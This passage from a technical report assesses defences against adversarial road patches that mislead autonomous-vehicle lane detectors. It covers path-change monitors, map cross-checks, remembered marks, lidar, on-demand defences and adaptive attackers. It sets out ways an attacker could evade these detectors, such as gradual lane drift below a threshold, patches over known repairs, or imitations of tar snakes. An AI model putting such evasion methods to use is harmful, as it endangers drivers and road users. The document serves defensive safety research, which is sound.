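2. It maps how much attention the network paid to each part of these images, and cuts out regions of high or low attention that overlap too little with the true lane lines.
3. It pastes the cut-outs into other training images, placing high-attention pieces in low-attention areas and the reverse.

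A tar snake that once caused a network error can therefore reappear in many training images alongside correctly labelled lane lines, without anyone having to label the tar snake.

The method raised the accuracy of two lane detectors, LaneATT and UFLD, by an average of 4.23%, compared with 1.24% for older methods such as changing the colours or blending two images. The simulated marks and other illusions had lowered these two detectors' accuracy by about 4.9 points on average, so the gain could make up for most of the loss, although part of the gain may be a general improvement in accuracy. Zhang and colleagues did not test the method as an attack detector, so they give no false positive rate. It could still reduce false alarms indirectly, because if the lane network ignores tar snakes, they are less likely to trigger a detector that monitors its output.

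Training on one kind of mark may not help with another. *AdROD* (Wu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) tested an object detector trained on stop signs with adversarial patches. Patches succeeded against stop signs in only 9% to 19% of images but against people in about two-thirds, which was no improvement over the detector without that training. A patch detector trained on tar snakes might similarly keep flagging puddles.

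Repair patches are the riskiest marks to include, because the Dirty Road Patch imitates them. Xu and colleagues guarded against missed attacks by training their detector with a heavier penalty for missing a fake lane than for rejecting a real one. Reversing those weights would probably reduce false alarms and let more attacks through.

### Alarming only when the planned path changes

A detector could stay silent about a suspicious mark unless it alters where the car is going. Antonante, Veer and colleagues (2023), in *Task-Aware Risk Estimation of Perception Failures for Autonomous Vehicles*, developed a monitor of this kind for errors in detecting other vehicles. They argue that such errors are too frequent for a car to make a safety manoeuvre after each one. When their software suspects an error, it constructs other versions of the scene that could be true and calculates

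relative risk = P(B > θ | A ≤ θ)

Here A is the danger to the planned path in the scene as the car perceived it, B is the danger in the alternative scene, and θ is the most danger the planner will accept. The result is the probability that a path that looks safe is dangerous.

For a lane camera, the monitor could measure danger by how far the path strays from the lane centre. Suppose the camera has mistaken a tar snake for a lane line, and the alternative scenes treat it as sealant. If the path looks safe in the perceived scene but leaves the lane in 80% of the alternatives, the relative risk is 0.8 and the monitor raises an alarm. If the camera had ignored the tar snake, the two sets of scenes would give the same path and the risk would be near zero.

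In 100 simulated scenarios, this monitor had twice the F1 score of the best competing method. *Task-Relevant Failure Detection for Trajectory Predictors in Autonomous Vehicles* (Farid, Veer and colleagues, 2022) applies the same principle to wrong predictions of how other road users will move. Neither study involved road marks.

On a road, the rule should remove most alarms caused by matt tar snakes, skid marks and repair patches, since cars usually drive past them normally. Chen and colleagues point out that only some adversarial patches lead to unsafe driving, so the rule would also remove alarms for attacks that fail. Alarms would remain for strong shadows, reflections and ghost markings that mislead the lane network.

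The comparison needs at least one source that the patch has not corrupted, and a car with a single camera may not have one. Liang, Jiao and colleagues (2021), in *End-to-End Analysis of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering Systems*, simulated OpenPilot approaching a Dirty Road Patch. The left line, the right line and the network's separately predicted path all bent left, so comparing them would have revealed little.

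The network's confidence in both lane lines was a better signal. It fell about 10 metres before the car reached the patch, while the car was still driving straight. A detector could treat low confidence as a first sign and wait for the path to bend before raising an alarm. But the attack takes about a second, and waiting would use up part of that time.

### Comparing the detected lane with a map

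A map is a source that a road patch can't alter. Sato, Wang and colleagues, in *A Cross-Verification Approach with Publicly Available Map for Detecting Off-Road Attacks*, a 2024 workshop paper, present LaneGuard, which needs only satellite positioning and a free map such as OpenStreetMap. It takes the planned route from the map, shifts it sideways so that it passes through the car, and aligns it with the car's direction of travel. It then measures the area between the route and the detected lane centre over the next 20 metres:

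δ = ∫₀²⁰ |route(x) − lane centre(x)| dx

LaneGuard reports an attack if δ exceeds 89.8 square metres, which corresponds to an average gap of 4.5 metres, more than the width of a highway lane. The average gap was about 1.5 metres in normal driving and about 7 metres under the Dirty Road Patch attack.

LaneGuard's threshold is so high that harmless marks should hardly ever trigger an alarm. A tar snake that moves the detected lane centre by 30 centimetres adds at most 6 square metres to δ. LaneGuard's false alarms have other causes. In one example, the software matched the car to the wrong point on the map, so the route began to curve about 100 metres too early. In another, the car was pointing slightly to the left of the road's direction.

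LaneGuard detected 89% of 80 simulated Dirty Road Patch attacks. Sato and colleagues chose the threshold that worked best on these same attacks, so the detection rate on new ones could be lower. LaneGuard also flagged 12% of the frames in 11,558 benign one-second scenarios, about 3.2 hours of driving in total. On a real highway, Sato and colleagues drove 2 kilometres at about 120 km/h and recorded no false positives. When they added a simulated attack to the detected lane centre, LaneGuard missed it four times, each for a single frame.

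The two results may be consistent, because the highway drive lasted only about a minute. If errors come in runs of about ten seconds, a minute contains six independent chances for a false alarm, and a system that is wrong 12% of the time would have no false alarms in 46% of such drives. If each second were independent, that figure would be only 0.05%. Long runs are plausible because a map error affects a whole stretch of road. Averaging δ over several frames did not reduce the false positives, and Sato and colleagues think this is because neighbouring frames give similar values.

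The highway may also have been easier than the recorded roads. The drive does not rule out the 12% result, but it is very weak evidence of a low rate. With no false alarms in 2 kilometres, the 95% upper limit on the false alarm rate is 1.5 per kilometre, six times the middle case.

The 12% figure also has limits, because the scenarios come from the same recordings as the attack clips and the same map errors may recur many times. Sato and colleagues also excluded clips in which the path calculated from the lane lines differed from the human driver's by a metre or more. This removed lane changes, as intended, but it could also have removed clips in which a harmless mark misled the lane detector.

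If LaneGuard's 12% false alarm rate applied to ordinary driving, it would raise false alarms for about 7 minutes of every hour. It could be more useful as a check on a patch detector. If the car reacted only when both raised an alarm, and their errors were independent, the middle case would fall from 25 false alarms an hour to 3. That is still too many for drivers, and the car would miss at least the 11% of attacks that LaneGuard missed.

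A gentler attack might also stay below the threshold. If the detected lane centre slanted steadily away from the route and was 1 metre off 20 metres ahead, δ would be only 10 square metres, yet a car that followed it would cross the edge of a highway lane within 15 metres. Sato and colleagues expect a gradual attack to give the driver enough time to react, but they leave testing this to future work.

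### Remembering known marks

A car could store the position and appearance of each mark that has triggered a false alarm, and suppress the alarm when it encounters the same mark again. This works better for tar snakes, repair patches and ghost markings, which stay in place, than for skid marks, shadows and puddles.

Commuters would benefit most from a car that remembers harmless marks. The driver who gets 220 alarms a year from one mark on the way to work would get only three if the car needed three passes to learn it. A driver on an unfamiliar road would gain nothing unless other cars had already reported the marks there. A manufacturer could share such reports across its fleet, but there seems to be no published test of this.

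The closest tested idea is a defence that uses a map to determine where it runs. *Lateral-Direction Localization Attack in High-Level Autonomous Driving* (2023) describes software that checks a self-driving car's estimated position against detected lane lines. The software can switch itself off where the map shows no lane markings, which avoids pointless alarms in places where the check can't work but leaves those places unprotected.

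Remembering marks would also leave some stretches of road unprotected, though these could be small. Phone-grade satellite positioning is accurate to about 4.9 metres, so the car would have to ignore about 10 metres of road around each stored mark. In the high case, with five alarms per kilometre, that is 5% of the road. An attacker could put a patch in one of these stretches, but a patch up to 36 metres long would extend well beyond it. If the car also compared the mark's appearance with the stored image, a large patch over a thin tar snake would stand out, but a patch laid exactly over a known repair would be harder to notice.

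A shared memory could also list a real patch as harmless. A patch computed for one version of OpenPilot often fails on another, so some cars would pass it safely and report it as harmless. Detectors in cars with the vulnerable version would then ignore it. The fleet could reduce this risk by keeping separate records for each software version, but it would have to collect reports of the same harmless marks again for every version.

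### Checking with another sensor

Lidar measures distance with laser pulses and records how strongly each surface reflects them. It supplies its own light, so a shadow that looks dark to the camera should be almost invisible to lidar. A car with both sensors could dismiss many alarms caused by shadows and sunlit strips. Lidar could also show that a tar snake is flat, which would help if the software had mistaken it for an obstacle or a pothole.

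A printed adversarial patch is nearly flat, like a tar snake or a repair, so flatness doesn't distinguish it from either. The strength of the lidar reflection might, if the patch material reflects laser light differently from asphalt, but fresh sealant and wet asphalt may also differ from dry asphalt. Sato and colleagues consider road patterns fundamentally hard for sensors other than cameras to detect. They add that lidar is expensive for ordinary cars and gives attackers another sensor to target.

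A lidar check could miss the attack in *On the Vulnerability of Lane Detectors to Physical Shadow Attack*, which uses a slotted canopy to cast bright strips of sunlight onto the road. The attacker can put the canopy on private property beside the road. Lidar would correctly detect no paint, but if the car therefore treated the strips as a harmless shadow and cancelled the alarm, the lane network would still follow them. A safer rule would cancel the alarm and also remove the strips from the lane calculation.

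### Switching on a stronger defence after a fault

Some defences run only when something looks wrong. AdROD-II, the on-demand version of Wu and colleagues' system, protects the detection of objects such as stop signs. A tracker predicts where each detected object should appear in the next frame. Objects that drive away or pass behind something usually shrink before they disappear, so AdROD-II responds only when a tracked object vanishes abruptly and stays missing for three frames. It then generates up to ten altered versions of the detection network and runs them one at a time until one finds the object. If none does for some time, it issues a warning and switches the extra networks off.

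The three-frame wait is a persistence rule, and Wu and colleagues tested other settings on a real stop sign with a printed patch.

| Frames before activation | Share of frames in which the attack succeeded |
|---|---|
| 1 | 3.3% |
| 3 | 5.8% |
| 5 | 7.9% |

When the defence waited only one frame, it activated almost every time an ordinary detection error made the detector briefly lose the sign. Waiting longer avoided many of these activations but left the sign undetected for longer. In a separate third-party test with a vehicle moving at 20 km/h, AdROD-II was less effective, reducing the attack's success rate from 72–76% to about 34%.

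Keeping the extra networks off mainly saves computing time. The system takes 1.03 times as long per image as the unprotected detector with them off, and about five times as long with them on. False activations therefore waste computing power, but most need not reach the driver. In simulated approaches at 40 km/h, the delay also meant that a car using AdROD-II occasionally missed the stop sign, because it had too few frames to track the sign before the patch took effect.

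A version of AdROD for lanes could detect when a line suddenly disappears or jumps sideways. Marks that leave the lane lines steady would never activate it, so most matt tar snakes and repairs should not cause false alarms. Glare, worn paint or a tar snake that begins to shine could still do so. However, AdROD is designed for attacks that hide real objects, and Wu and colleagues exclude attacks that create false ones. A road patch that bends the detected lines gradually, or adds a new one, might never produce the sudden loss that the trigger requires.

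### Handling an alarm without a driver alert

The car can also respond to an alarm without telling the driver. The mildest response is to log it, which causes no annoyance but gives no immediate protection. The logs could help a manufacturer find real patches, but somebody would have to sort them. In the earlier example with one attack per million kilometres, there are 10,000 false alarms for every attack, and checking them at one minute each would take about 170 hours. Grouping reports from the same place would reduce the work considerably.

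A stronger response is to give the camera less weight, but this can fail if the patch also distorts what the car relies on instead. OpenPilot already combines the lane lines and the predicted path according to its confidence in the lines. In Liang and Jiao's simulation, that confidence fell at the patch and OpenPilot relied more on the predicted path, but the patch had bent that too, and the car still left its lane.

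Jiao, Liang and colleagues (2021) tried to solve this problem in *End-to-end Uncertainty-based Mitigation of Adversarial Attacks to Automated Lane Centering*. When confidence drops below a threshold, their system estimates how uncertain each point on the lane lines is and steers within cautious limits. It also brakes and reuses the most confident result from the past 0.35 seconds. In simulation, the Dirty Road Patch moved the unprotected car 0.8 to 1.2 metres sideways and the protected car 0.1 to 0.4 metres, a reduction of 55% to 91%.

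The stored results help mainly at the start of an attack. At the simulated speed of 20 metres a second, the car travels 7 metres in 0.35 seconds, but one of the patches was 96 metres long. Once the car is well inside such a patch, every stored frame shows it. Jiao and colleagues do not report a false activation rate for ordinary roads, where glare or worn paint could also lower the network's confidence.

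Their system applies the maximum allowed braking, which a driver would notice. Braking this hard for a tar snake on a busy highway could be more dangerous than a needless beep. Even a gentle response reduces availability, the share of time the system works normally. *Fault-Tolerant Perception for Automated Driving A Lightweight Monitoring Approach* (2021) identifies this loss as the direct result of a monitor's false alarms. The table assumes that each alarm puts lane centring into a cautious mode for five seconds at 100 km/h.

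| Case | False alarms per hour | Time in cautious mode |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.4 | 2 seconds an hour |
| Middle | 25 | About 2 minutes an hour |
| High | 500 | 50% to 70% of the time, depending on how much the alarms overlap |

In the middle case, a driver might not notice the cautious mode if it only made the steering slightly less precise. In the high case, lane centring would be restricted for much of the journey. If the car handed control back to the driver instead, even 25 interruptions an hour would probably be worse than 25 beeps.

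### Attackers who imitate harmless marks

Any rule that makes the detector ignore a harmless mark also gives attackers something to exploit. If the detector ignores winding black lines, an attacker can try to compute a pattern that looks like sealant. If it ignores repairs in known places, an attacker can put a patch over one of them. Researchers have already designed attacks that imitate ordinary road features. The Dirty Road Patch looks like a repair, and the slotted canopy imitates light coming through a fence. *Asymmetry Vulnerability and Physical Attacks on Online Map Construction for Autonomous Driving* (2025) also lists shadows and tyre marks among the features that attacks on lane detection exploit.

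The usual reply is that each restriction leaves the attacker with fewer effective patterns, and some experiments support this. When Liang, Jiao and colleagues let the attacker alter 30% or 50% of the patch's pixels, the simulated car left the road, but at 10% it became less stable but stayed in its lane. Tarchoun and colleagues' low-entropy patches also lost most of their effect. However, the Dirty Road Patch remained highly successful under its limits on colour and brightness. A tar snake's narrow shape might restrict the attacker more than a repair's colour does, because it leaves much less area for the pattern.

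The best way to settle this is to test the defence against attackers who know about it and design patches to evade it. Xu and colleagues did this for their lane verifier. Their attacker first altered the image until the lane network reported a chosen fake line, then altered the pixels along that line until the verifier accepted it. When the verifier was set to reject about 4% of real lines, it missed 3.9% of fake lines from an ordinary whole-image attack and 9.8% from the attack designed to evade it. When it was set to reject 1% of real lines, it missed 16% and 50%. Knowing the defence therefore helped the attacker more at the setting with fewer false alarms. However, a whole-image attack is much less restricted than a road patch, and at the 1% setting the verifier missed far fewer of the patches designed to evade it.

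Wu and colleagues tested the continuous version of their system, AdROD-I, against attackers who knew everything except the random numbers that generate its networks. The attack's success rate rose from 19.5% to at most 25.7%. When the attacker also tried to make the networks agree, the patches became less effective because that goal conflicted with hiding the sign. The tests used images of stop signs and did not cover AdROD-II's trigger. An attacker could try to evade the trigger by hiding the sign before the tracker detects it.

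Evidence for the other remedies is thinner. Sato and colleagues did not test a gradual attack against LaneGuard, and they warn that researchers keep defeating new defences. A simultaneous attack on the lane camera and the car's position could bypass checks that compare the two. Nobody seems to have tested a patch that imitates a tar snake against a detector trained to ignore tar snakes. Such a test would need to measure how often the patch evades the detector and how often it still steers the car out of its lane, because a successful attack requires both.
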